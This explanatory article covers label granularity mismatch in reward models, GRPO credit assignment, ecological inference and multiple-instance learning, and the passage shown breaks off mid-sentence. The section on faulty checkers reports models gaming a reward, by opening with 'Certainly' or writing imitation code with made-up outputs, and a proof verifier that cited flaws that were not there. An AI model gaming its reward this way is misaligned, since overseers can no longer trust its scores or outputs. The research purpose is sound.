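# Label granularity mismatch in reward models and evaluations

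## Units of labelling and how a label can fit the whole but not the parts

Label granularity mismatch is a problem in training and grading AI systems that arises when a label covers a whole output but the quality of its parts is what matters. These parts may be the steps of a mathematical solution, the claims in a document, or the actions in the full run of an AI agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions). Even when the label is correct for the whole output, training on it can reward a wrong step in a successful output or punish a sound step in a failed one.

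Most of the research concerns large language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then usually continue with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs, a grader gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more likely.

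### Where the reward comes from

A reward model is a grader that developers train to score outputs. In the most common version, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Two other designs matter more for reasoning tasks, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares them. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels on only the final result, which is called outcome supervision. A process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on each intermediate step, which is called process supervision, and it gives a score at the end of every step, typically correct, neutral or incorrect.

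In the standard design, an outcome reward model (ORM) scores every token of a solution, but its developers make the training labels by copying one verdict on the final answer onto every token. The score at token 200 is therefore a forecast of whether the final answer will be correct, though it can easily be misread as a judgement of the reasoning at that point. A reasoning error that does not change the final answer does not affect the labels.

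Reward models are useful even without further training of the language model. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N outputs for one prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A scoring mistake there affects only that selection, whereas in reinforcement learning it affects the model's later behaviour.

When a program can check the result, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which doesn't need a learned reward model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a checker that extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs the generated code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method popular. The check is cheap and needs no human annotators. It is also the simplest form of outcome supervision, since a solution of 20,000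 tokens receives only one bit of feedback.

### Three separate choices

The terms "coarse" and "fine-grained", which people often use for rewards, don't fully describe a reward, because its designer has three things to decide and they can vary independently.

The unit of judgement is the piece of output that a grader labels, such as a solution, a step or a claim. The aggregation rule is the function, such as the average, product or minimum, that combines the scores of the parts into a score for the whole. The unit of credit is the piece of output that training makes more or less likely because of the label.

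The rule for combining step scores into a solution score can by itself reverse a ranking. Suppose a PRM gives five steps of one solution 0.9 and the sixth 0.1, and gives all six steps of another solution 0.7. The first solution has the higher average, 0.77 against 0.70, but the second has the higher minimum, 0.7 against 0.1, and the higher product, about 0.12 against 0.06.

Judgement and credit come apart most clearly in work on factual writing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model at Meta to write long answers with fewer false statements. Their grader splits an answer into individual claims and checks each against web evidence, so the unit of judgement is the claim. If F of the T claims turn out to be supported, the reward is

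R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0),

where λ and μ are weights. The second term stops the model from raising its precision by writing very little, and the third stops it from padding the answer with true but irrelevant facts. All the claim-by-claim work then collapses into the single number R. The training algorithm subtracts the average R of the other answers to the same question (and this one), and multiplies every token by the difference. Take an answer with 19 supported claims and one invention. If it beats its group's average, the tokens of the invented claim become more likely along with the rest. So do the tokens of the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, which the claim checker never reads.

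*BALTO* (2026) still judges factuality claim by claim, but assigns credit to individual tokens. Tokens in unsupported claims get a negative weight, tokens in supported claims get a positive one, and tokens outside any checkable claim get nothing from the factuality reward. When a response has both kinds of claim, the positive and negative totals cancel exactly, which shifts probability from unsupported claims to supported ones instead of making the whole response less likely.

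A design can also score smaller units than it labels. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, object to a "mismatch in granularity" in ordinary reward models and build one that scores sentences. But its training labels still compare whole responses, so the model has to infer sentence scores from them, a kind of problem studied in multiple-instance learning. It defines a sentence's score as the change in a running score when that sentence is added, then sums the sentence scores using learned weights. The weights must differ because equal weights would make the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the final running score minus the initial one, and the model would again be a response-level one.

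Finer labels are not always better. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) used three reward models, each for a different kind of error. Two worked on sentences or parts of sentences. The third worked on the full text because it measured whether the response left out needed information, which can't be judged from any single sentence.

### How GRPO spreads one reward over every token

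The algorithm behind much of RLVR is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of solutions, and each earns a reward r_i. GRPO then computes an advantage for each solution,

A_i = (r_i − mean)/std,

where the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. A positive advantage marks a solution that did better than its siblings.

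The model's probability of writing a whole solution is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so the logarithm is a sum over tokens. The algorithm moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises this sum, scaled by A_i, so every token in the solution receives the same multiplier. Filler sentences in a successful solution get the same reinforcement as the step that solved the problem. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the shared multiplier as a theorem and concludes that GRPO can rank solutions against each other but not the tokens within one.

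In GRPO, when all the solutions in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*).

### A worked example

Take one problem and four solutions of six steps each, with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Software that divides by G − 1 instead of the group size G when it computes the standard deviation gets ±0.87, with the same signs.)

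Every step of the first solution is sound. The second mistakenly doubles a length in step 2 and mistakenly halves it in step 5, so the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. The third is sound until its last step, which contains an error. The fourth is wrong at every step. If a labeller judges each step only on whether it follows from what it starts with, steps 3 and 4 of the second solution count as sound, even though they use the doubled length.

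| Solution | Sound steps | Wrong steps | Reward | Advantage of every token | Steps pushed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 |
| Third | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| Fourth | 0 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Training rewards two incorrect steps and penalizes five correct ones, so 7 of the 24 steps receive the wrong training signal, even though the checker labelled all four solutions correctly.

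A label based only on the final answer can be wrong about individual steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can reach the right answer through "flawed logic or fortunate errors". Such a solution is usually called a flawed positive, which *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines as one with a correct final answer and at least one logically invalid step. Failed solutions can also contain many good steps. *InT* (2026) located the first error in failed solutions and found that more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step, so GRPO penalizes at least fifty good steps in each of those solutions. The imbalance is worse for agents, which can take many correct actions after a mistake. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites one software-engineering set-up in which a run averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so one bad tool call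 early on can bring the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it.

Perfect step labels would remove most, but not necessarily all, of the seven misdirected pushes. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process-supervised GRPO, which normalizes the step rewards across the group and gives each token the sum of the rewards for its own step and all later ones. If sound steps earn 1 and wrong steps 0, a sound step in the example is worth about +0.77 after normalization and a wrong one about −1.29. The wrong step at the end of the third solution gives the sound step just before it a total of −0.52, while the four earlier steps have positive totals. The number of misdirected pushes falls from 7 to 1. If the second solution's two errors were at steps 3 and 4 instead, the number would be 3. Even with perfect step labels, the credit for a step therefore depends on the steps that follow it.

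### Mismatch and label error

Granularity mismatch differs from plain label error, in which the verdict on the whole is itself wrong. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", and a test suite with too few tests may pass a broken program. A better checker fixes these errors but does not correct the labels on the 7 steps in 24.

Whether a case is a label error or a mismatch depends on what the reward is for. Gupta and Joshi define a verifier's errors against the reward that the designer intends, and they note that if the intention is to reward valid reasoning, a right answer with flawed steps becomes a false positive. The second solution in the example would then be a label error. The third solution is a mismatch under either intention, because "not fully valid" is true of the whole solution but the penalty also falls on its five sound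 steps. Stricter grading of whole solutions can therefore keep flawed steps from being rewarded, but it does not remove the penalty on sound ones.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a case of this mismatch in training a grader. Shao and colleagues had experts score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then predict the score. The reward depended on the format and on how close the predicted score was to the experts', so a verifier could receive full reward on a flawed proof while listing flaws that did not exist. The team added a second model to check whether the listed problems were real. On held-out proofs, the second model's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same, so measuring that accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement.

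### What averaging can and cannot repair

RLVR has produced models that are very good at mathematics, so the seven misdirected pushes cannot fully describe its effect. Training runs over many groups, and some of the misdirected pushes cancel.

The simplest case is a shared opening. If the third solution began with exactly the same five steps as the first, those steps would get +1 from one solution and −1 from the other, and the net push would be zero. Over many samples, an opening that usually leads to success collects more positive pushes than negative ones. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) puts the general point in a formula. Imagine that each token makes some hidden contribution a_t to the result, and that these contributions add up to the solution's advantage. The multiplier on token t is then

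A = a_t + (the sum of all the other tokens' contributions).

The first term is the signal, and the second is noise from the rest of the solution. In a long solution, the noise is far larger than the signal. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise, provided that the rest of the solution is unrelated to token t.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, work out when averaging favours sound reasoning. Let p be the share of solutions whose reasoning is fully sound, α the chance that a sound solution gets the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does. In a large group, the expected advantage is

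(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for a sound solution, and −p(α − β)/σ for an unsound one,

with σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3 these come to about +0.61 and −0.61. Three unsound solutions in ten still get a positive push, but the other seven outweigh them. Everything hangs on α being larger than β, which Wen and colleagues assume on the ground that pretraining gives models a strong sense of logic. That seems reasonable for sound and unsound reasoning taken in bulk.

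It is much less safe for a particular bad habit. The same algebra holds for any feature of a solution, with α now the success rate of solutions that have the feature and β the rate of those that lack it. Suppose that on some hard problem the model guesses a pattern from small cases half the time and is right in 60% of those attempts, while its real derivations go wrong so often that only 20% succeed. The guess then has an expected advantage of about +0.41. Taking more samples makes that figure more precise but does not move it towards zero. Ding and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RLVR. Its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct solutions that were flawed stayed near 30%.

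Experiments on label error show the same difference between random and systematic mistakes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Moderate random flips of the reward mostly delayed learning. Rewarding any output that contained a chosen keyword did lasting damage, and how much depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word, and its accuracy levelled off below the level reached with a clean checker. With "python", it learned to write imitation code with made-up outputs, and by Gupta and Joshi's account its accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When a keyword earned the false reward only half the time, the model did not learn to use it, because the link between the keyword and the reward was too weak.

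A collapse like that can happen only if the checker rewards wrong answers. When the checker makes no mistakes, a habit can spread only if it occurs alongside right answers, so final-answer accuracy is comparatively safe and the damage is to the steps. How much that matters depends on what people want from the output. Someone who needs only the number may never notice a pair of cancelling errors, but those errors make a proof invalid.

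## What statistics says about inferring members from group totals

Statisticians use the term ecological inference for estimating something about individuals from group totals or averages. ("Ecological" refers to the groups, which are usually areas on a map.) For example, election officials publish how a precinct voted but not how each person voted, so a researcher who wants to know how Black and white residents voted has to work from precinct totals. An ecological fallacy is a wrong conclusion drawn by treating a pattern among groups as a pattern among their members. For a reward model, the group is a document or a solution, and the members are its claims or steps.

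### The same people at two levels

The classic demonstration that correlations between groups can differ from correlations between individuals is W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Robinson used 1930 US census data on race and literacy for people aged ten and over. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals. The correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the census's nine regions.

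The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy even changed sign, from 0.118 across individuals to −0.619 across the nine regions. About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, but regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This suggests that immigrants had settled where more of the other residents could read.

Robinson explained the gap with a two-by-two table of race and literacy for each region. The regional correlation uses only the row and column totals of these tables, while the individual correlation uses the four cells inside. Many different sets of cell values fit the same totals.

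*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives an example from the 1968 US presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace ran as a third-party candidate. Wallace did worse in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, but better in such counties in neighbouring North Carolina. The North Carolina pattern arose because white voters there supported him more heavily in counties where more Black people lived. In a survey covering the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted said they voted for him. Someone with only the North Carolina totals might wrongly conclude that Black voters there favoured Wallace.

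### One equation for several unknowns

A short derivation shows what a total leaves open. Suppose a document contains N claims in K categories, such as numerical and non-numerical. If category k has N_k claims and a fraction B_k of them are supported, it contributes N_k·B_k supported claims. Adding up the categories and dividing by N gives

Y = X_1·B_1 + X_2·B_2 + … + X_K·B_K,

where Y is the supported share of all the claims and X_k = N_k/N is the share of claims in category k. Kuriwaki and McCartan call this the accounting identity. It holds exactly, without any statistical assumption.

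A grader who scores the whole document and counts the categories knows Y and every X, but none of the Bs. Each document adds one equation and K unknowns, so a thousand documents with two categories give 1,000 equations in 2,000 unknowns. The unknowns outnumber the equations no matter how many documents are collected.

The identity applies when the label on the whole is an average over the parts, as with a factual-precision score or a benchmark average. It does not apply to a check of the final answer, which is not an average of step labels. A common assumption for such checks is that one bad step makes the whole solution wrong, which requires different mathematics.

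### Bounds that need no assumption

The equation has no unique solution, but it limits the possible answers. Suppose a document has 100 claims, 60 of them numerical, and the grader reports only that 80 are supported. At most 40 of the supported claims can be non-numerical, so at least 40 of the 60 numerical claims must be supported. All 60 may be, so the supported share of numerical claims is between 67% and 100%. By the same reasoning, the share for the other 40 claims is between 50% and 100%.

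Duncan and Davis published the general rule in 1953. For a category with share X, as Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) restate it in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, it amounts to

max{0, (Y − (1 − X))/X} ≤ B ≤ min{1, Y/X}.

Given the total, each of the two rates in the example also determines the other. If 67% of the numerical claims are supported, all of the others must be, and if all of the numerical claims are supported, only half of the others can be. Numerical claims could therefore be much less reliable than the rest, or much more reliable, and the total would still be 80.

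Bounds are widest for small categories. If only 10 of the 100 claims were numerical, their bounds would run from 0% to 100%. The bounds for any single claim are just as wide, unless the grader reports that every claim is supported or that none is.

Totals for smaller groups can narrow the range a good deal. Suppose the same 100 claims come from two documents with separate totals. The first has 45 numerical claims and 5 others, with 30 supported overall. The second has 15 numerical claims and 35 others, with all 50 supported. Then between 25 and 30 of the numerical claims in the first document are supported, as are all 15 in the second. Together that is 40 to 45 out of 60, or 67% to 75%. With only the single total, the figure could have been as high as 100%. The range narrowed because one document was mostly numerical and the other had no errors. It would not have narrowed if the two documents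 had the same mix of claims and the same score.

### Goodman regression and the condition it needs

Getting a single number instead of a range requires an assumption. Goodman regression plots each group's average outcome against the share of its members in a category and fits a straight line. In the claims example, a document with no numerical claims would sit at X = 0 and one with only numerical claims at X = 1. The line's height at X = 0 estimates the support rate for non-numerical claims, and its height at X = 1 estimates the rate for numerical claims, even if no such documents exist.

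This works if the support rates are the same in every document, or if they vary in a way that is unrelated to the documents' make-up. Formally, Kuriwaki and McCartan require that the expected rates B not depend on the shares X or on the size of the group. They call this condition "coarsening completely at random", where coarsening means replacing individual records with averages. It plays the same role as random assignment in an experiment. A weaker version, coarsening at random, requires this only among groups that are alike on some measured characteristics, such as income or region. An analyst who believes the weaker version holds can include those characteristics in the regression.

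North Carolina in 1968 violates the strong version, because white support for Wallace rose with the Black share of the population. Controlling for local history may not fix this. Kuriwaki and McCartan consider the share of each county's people who were enslaved in 1860, which predicts both the Black share of voters and the Wallace vote. It predicts the Black share so well that counties with similar histories have little variation in Black share left for fitting a line.

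Group data alone cannot confirm the condition. Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina point out in *Ecological fallacy and covariates* (2015) that the regression's errors are uncorrelated with the shares by construction, whether or not the condition holds. An estimate outside the Duncan-Davis bounds reveals a problem, but one inside them is little evidence that the condition holds. Letting each of the two rates vary linearly with X doesn't solve this, because the model then has four parameters and, as Jiang and colleagues show, the group averages determine only three quantities.

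### Tests against individual records

Researchers can check the estimates in the few cases where they have the individual records. Kuriwaki and McCartan used North Carolina's public voter file, which lists the race and party registration of about 5.1 million people in 2,465 precincts. In the file, 19.5% of white voters and 73.8% of Black voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 54 points. All four methods they tried on the precinct averages overestimated this gap. Gary King's popular 1997 method, which combines regression with the Duncan-Davis bounds, estimated the gap at 72 points. His method still relies on coarsening completely at random. A newer method that adjusted for education, income, age, population density and distance to a city reduced the error by 6 points.

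Part of the reason is that Black voters in precincts with many Black residents are more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the far end of the line. Something similar happened with ticket splitting, which means voting for different parties for different offices. In one part of Wisconsin, ballot records showed that 16% of Joe Biden's voters had backed the Republican candidate for the House. The regression line put that figure at 9% and implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had backed the same candidate. In both applications, the group data exaggerated the differences between the categories. The direction of the error depends on the confounding, but large differences between kinds of claims or steps may be exaggerated in the same way when they are inferred from whole-output scores.

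Jiang and colleagues had more success by trying only to narrow the bounds, not replace them with one number. They collected 459 datasets with known answers, but their method is meant only for datasets that pass two checks. The range from their regression must overlap the Duncan-Davis range, and the Duncan-Davis range must be narrower than 70 percentage points. An analyst can apply both checks without knowing the true answer. Only 181 datasets, about 40%, passed. For those, the new bounds at the team's preferred setting were about 45% narrower on average and contained the true value in 177 cases.

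In the test most relevant to reward models, Gnaldi and colleagues used records of who voted in a 2012 primary in Palermo, by sex and age, for 564,405 eligible voters at 593 polling stations. They fitted one model to the station totals and another to the individual records. The model fitted to totals predicted the number of voters at each station slightly better, with a typical error of 15.5 voters against 15.9, but its errors for some groups of age and sex were much larger. An overestimate for one group can offset an underestimate for another, leaving the station total about right. The proof verifier of Shao and colleagues had the same weakness, since it could give a proof an accurate score while citing flaws that weren't there.

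### Learning from label proportions

The regressions above use only the make-up of each group. A reward model also reads the text of each member, so its task is closer to a machine-learning problem called learning from label proportions. In that problem, the learner sees the features of every member of a group (a "bag") but only the average of their labels, and must predict each member's label. The intended application in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (Applebaum, Dick and colleagues, 2026) is web advertising, where browser privacy rules let an advertiser learn how many clicks led to a purchase but not which ones.

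Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, compare two ways to train on such data. Let ȳ be the average label of a bag and f(x_i) the model's prediction for member i. The bag-level loss compares averages with averages:

(ȳ − the mean of f(x_i) over the bag)².

The instance-level loss gives every member the bag's label and compares them one at a time:

the mean over the bag of (ȳ − f(x_i))².

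A bag with one supported and one unsupported claim has ȳ = 0.5. Predictions of 1 and 0 give a bag-level loss of zero, but so do predictions of 0 and 1. Only other bags can show which pair is right. The instance-level loss is 0.25 for either pair and zero if both predictions are 0.5. In general, the instance-level loss equals the bag-level loss plus the variance of the predictions within the bag, so it penalizes a model for telling the members apart.

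Both designs have counterparts among reward models. The standard outcome reward model copies one verdict onto every token, so it uses an instance-level loss. The sentence-level model of Qiu and colleagues adds up sentence scores before comparing responses, so its loss is closer to a bag-level one. Both matches are loose because neither a verdict on the final answer nor a human preference is an average of labels on the parts.

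Copying a bag's label onto each of its members has an advantage when data are scarce. For linear models, Javanmard and colleagues show that the bag-level loss gives unbiased but noisy estimates, while the instance-level loss, which uses the copied labels, gives less noisy but biased ones. By their formulas, with five examples per bag and ten examples per parameter, the instance-level loss does better when the signal-to-noise ratio is below about 1.5. With unlimited data, it shrinks every effect to 1/k of its true size, where k is the size of the bag, but preserves the ranking of the members.

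Larger bags still lose information. Applebaum and colleagues construct an estimate of the individual-level loss that is right on average and whose variance does not grow with bag size. In the general case, the resulting model's excess error shrinks as 1/√m with m bags, whereas individual labels would give 1/√n with n members. For 100,000 claims in bags of 100, the error is about ten times larger than with individual labels, ignoring constants.

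The reasoning behind these results assumes that bags are filled at random. Suppose 80% of all claims are supported and the claims are sorted at random into bags of ten. The other nine claims in a bag then contribute 7.2 supported claims on average, whatever the tenth is like. Subtracting 7.2 from the bag's count gives an estimate of the tenth claim's label that is very noisy but correct on average. In a real document, one model wrote all the claims in answer to one prompt, so a claim's neighbours tend to share its difficulties, and subtracting the overall average no longer removes their influence.

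### An illustration with hard prompts

Research on reward models does not seem to use ecological inference. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "ecological fallacy" to language models, but uses it to mean the mistake of treating texts by the same author as independent. The numbers below are therefore invented for illustration.

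Suppose each document has 100 claims, and hard prompts lead a model to write more numerical claims and make more errors of every kind.

| Prompt | Numerical claims supported | Other claims supported | All claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) | 86% |
| Hard | 42 of 60 (70%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 62% |

Numerical claims are more reliable than the others on both kinds of prompt, and slightly more reliable overall, at 75% against 73%, if the two kinds of prompt are equally common. A grader who sees only the last column sees the score fall by 24 points as the numerical share rises by 40. The Goodman line through the two points gives support rates of 38% for numerical claims and 98% for the others. These rates reproduce both totals exactly and lie inside the Duncan-Davis bounds for both documents, so the grader could not tell from the document scores that the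 rates are wrong.

A reward model that learned this pattern would give lower scores to numerical claims. In best-of-N sampling, it would tend to pick answers with fewer numbers, and those answers would be slightly worse.

Comparing answers to the same prompt, as GRPO and most human preference labels do, would remove the problem in the table because it holds the confounder, prompt difficulty, constant. But the same false pattern can still appear within a single group if its cause differs between answers to one prompt. For instance, some answers might go into more detail, which could bring both more numbers and more mistakes about names and dates.

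### What this implies for a trained reward model

Ecological inference describes what can be determined from the labels alone, but a reward model usually starts from a language model that already encodes a good deal of arithmetic and many facts. Such a model may detect false claims more easily than the misleading pattern in the table, and so learn to score claims correctly even when only whole documents are labelled. The theory therefore cannot show that any particular reward model scores the parts wrongly, but it shows that accuracy on whole outputs is weak evidence that the parts are scored correctly, as the Palermo model also demonstrates.

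Any method that derives scores for parts from labels on wholes must add an assumption. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) state theirs openly in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. They train only on response-level labels, but define the reward for a response y as β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. Like the sum that GRPO works with, this reward splits into a score for each token and therefore for each step. The form of the reward is the assumption that lets them infer step scores from response labels, just as coarsening at random is the assumption behind Goodman regression. The response-level labels cannot settle whether the low-scoring steps are the invalid ones.

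Experiments on a trained reward model can reveal more than its training labels. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports tests that altered numbers in the input, shuffled or shortened the question, and removed steps from the solution to see how scores changed. It concludes that current reward models rely heavily on complete reasoning steps or learned patterns instead of understanding the problem. Such tests need no step labels, but they show only which parts of the input affect a score. Measuring how often a reward model penalizes sound steps requires correct labels for at least a sample of steps, just as checking the North Carolina estimates required the voter file.

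## Learning step labels from whole-solution labels with multiple-instance learning

One bad step can be enough to fail a whole solution, so a check of the final answer is not an average over the steps. Machine-learning researchers have studied labels of this kind since the 1990s under the name multiple-instance learning. The labelled group is again called a bag, and its unlabelled members are called instances.

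### Key chains and molecules

*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduces the problem with the example of a locksmith. Everyone in an office has a key chain, and one key on each chain opens the supply room. The locksmith has to work out what shape of key opens the door, but is given only whole chains and can't try the lock.

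The real application was drug design. A molecule changes shape as its bonds rotate, and it is active if at least one of its shapes fits a particular site on a larger molecule. A test shows whether the molecule is active but not which shape was responsible. If 1 stands for positive and 0 for negative, the label of a bag B with instances x_1 to x_n is

y(B) = max{y(x_1), …, y(x_n)}.

This is the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning: a bag is positive if and only if it contains at least one positive instance.

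A negative bag label gives the label of every instance in the bag, while a positive one shows only that at least one instance is positive. If "positive" means "contains an error", every step of a correct solution is in effect labelled, and only the step labels in wrong solutions have to be inferred. This is a much better position than having only averages, but it depends entirely on the standard assumption being true.

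Dietterich and colleagues also tested methods that ignore the problem and treat every shape of an active molecule as active. Developers do the same when they copy one verdict onto every token to train an outcome reward model (ORM). The larger of two datasets had 102 molecules, 39 of which people had classed as musks by smell. The best method searched for the responsible shape in each active molecule and classified 89.2% of molecules correctly. Among the methods that ignored the problem, an ordinary neural network classified 67.7% correctly and a decision tree 58.8%, which is less than the 61.8% available from calling every molecule inactive.

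Some of that gap arose because the best method looked for upper and lower limits on a molecule's dimensions, a form of rule that suited the task. But two methods that used the same kind of rule and ignored the multiple-instance problem reached only 66.7% and 72.6%. Most of the methods that ignored the problem produced many false positives, since one wrongly flagged shape makes the whole molecule positive.

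*FreePRM* (2025) trains a process reward model (PRM) by giving each step a provisional label based on the final outcome. When the outcome doesn't settle whether a step is right, the model can put probability on a third class, "buffer". A model could satisfy this objective by putting all its probability on the buffer, so the training procedure adds randomness to prevent this.

### Good verdicts on bags, bad verdicts on instances

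A classifier can label bags accurately and instances poorly, or the reverse. *Multiple Instance Learning*, a 2016 survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, gives an extreme case in which a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the instances in every negative bag. It labels 99% of those instances correctly but gets every negative bag wrong.

Once the classifier has found one positive instance in a positive bag, its other errors in that bag don't change its prediction for the bag. In a wrong solution, it can miss four other mistakes or flag ten sound steps and still give the same verdict. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that the best classifier of bags is rarely the best classifier of instances. The Palermo turnout model had a similar weakness.

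Some problems don't fit the standard assumption. A picture shows a beach only if it has both sand and water, and a traffic jam takes many cars. Carbonneau and colleagues use the term "collective assumption" for all cases where more than one instance determines the bag's label, which would include the averages used in ecological inference.

Modern methods usually train a neural network to score each instance, combine the scores with a pooling function, and compute the loss by comparing the result with the bag's label. The pooling function determines how the loss gradient is distributed among the instances. Average pooling distributes it evenly, max pooling sends all of it to the instance with the highest score, and attention pooling learns a weight for each instance.

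The order of scoring and pooling also matters, as two methods for detecting hallucinations (invented content) in a model's response show. Both treat the response as a bag of tokens. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) scores every token and uses the k highest scores, assuming that only a few tokens carry the hallucination. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) pools the network's internal representations of the tokens and then scores the result once. That score can be enough to judge the response as a whole, but the method doesn't score individual tokens.

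### Rewards for single actions from labelled runs

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) applies multiple-instance learning to agents. Each bag is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run, and its label is the return, the total reward for the run. Because the label is a sum, the problem falls under the collective assumption.

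"Non-Markovian" means that the reward for an action depends on earlier events as well as the current state. In the Key task, an agent moves around a map, and its recorded state is only its position. A treasure zone gives a reward only if the agent has already collected a key from another zone. In the Timer task, the treasure zone subtracts a point per time step up to step 50 and adds a point per step after that. The other tasks are a map with a moving treasure zone, a map where time spent charging increases the reward, and a harder version of a standard moon-landing simulation.

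The team compared several networks with a memory that carries information forward through the trajectory. One read the trajectory and predicted its return from the final state of the memory. The team calculated each step's reward as the change in predicted return when that step was added. Other versions predicted a reward at every step during training and summed these rewards.

On the Key task, the network that predicted only the return had the lowest return error, with a mean squared error of 0.360. Its error on single-step rewards was 0.010, barely better than the 0.011 of a network with no memory. The best network that summed step rewards had a return error of 0.391 and a step error of only 0.001. The return-only network probably predicted step rewards poorly because of the cancellation that Qiu and colleagues avoided by using unequal weights. Because of this cancellation, the return labels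 don't directly constrain the intermediate predictions.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards. Agents trained with the best network did nearly as well as agents that had the true rewards and the missing information, and did better on the Timer and moon-landing tasks. Except on the Timer rewards, the best network also did better than the memoryless network did with clean labels until at least 30% of its return labels were swapped.

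These results show that step rewards can be recovered from labels on whole runs, but the conditions were favourable. A program computed the returns exactly, and a numerical return contains much more information than a pass or fail. The team also knew in advance that two numbers were enough to represent the missing information, and sized the memory accordingly.

### A solution as a bag of prefixes

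In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a PRM using only pass-or-fail labels on the final answer. They object to the two usual ways of doing this. One adds up step scores, as the reward of Yuan and colleagues does, which gives every step equal credit whether or not it is correct. The other completes the solution several times from each step and counts the correct answers, which makes a step's label depend on what comes after it.

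Jia and colleagues instead use weakest-link credit assignment, in which a solution is correct if and only if all of its steps are. Each instance is a prefix, meaning the question and all the steps up to some point. Its label is 1 if it contains an error and 0 otherwise. They label prefixes rather than single steps because the correctness of a step that builds on an earlier error is hard to define.

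If a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the labels never decrease along the solution. For example, a four-step solution with its first error in step 3 has the labels 0, 0, 1, 1. The first 1 marks the first error, which is also what models must find in ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-checked mathematical solutions. The solution's label is the maximum of its prefix labels, as in the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning.

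The rule that labels only rise does not fit a model that notices its mistake and backtracks. Jia and colleagues suggest rewriting each prefix as the set of claims the model still relies on at that point, which would remove abandoned errors, but they did not test the idea. This gap is significant because current reasoning models often backtrack.

### Why taking the maximum fails

Max pooling, which copies the standard assumption, fails here because the prefixes overlap. The last prefix is the whole solution, so its label always equals the bag's label, and a network can fit the training data perfectly by classifying the last prefix correctly and predicting 0 for all the others. For the four-step solution, the predictions 0, 0, 0, 1 have the same maximum as the correct 0, 0, 1, 1, so the loss doesn't favour the correct predictions. The last prefix is also the easiest to classify because it includes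 the final answer.

A network that does this is an ORM. Jia and colleagues saw this behavior when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with max pooling. On wrong solutions, the predicted chance of an error stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped. The network's score on the MATH part of ProcessBench rose early in training and then collapsed. Attention pooling has the same weakness, because the network can learn to put all the weight on the last prefix.

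### A softer maximum

Their solution is softmax-weighted-sum pooling. If p_t is the predicted probability that prefix t contains an error, the score for the solution is

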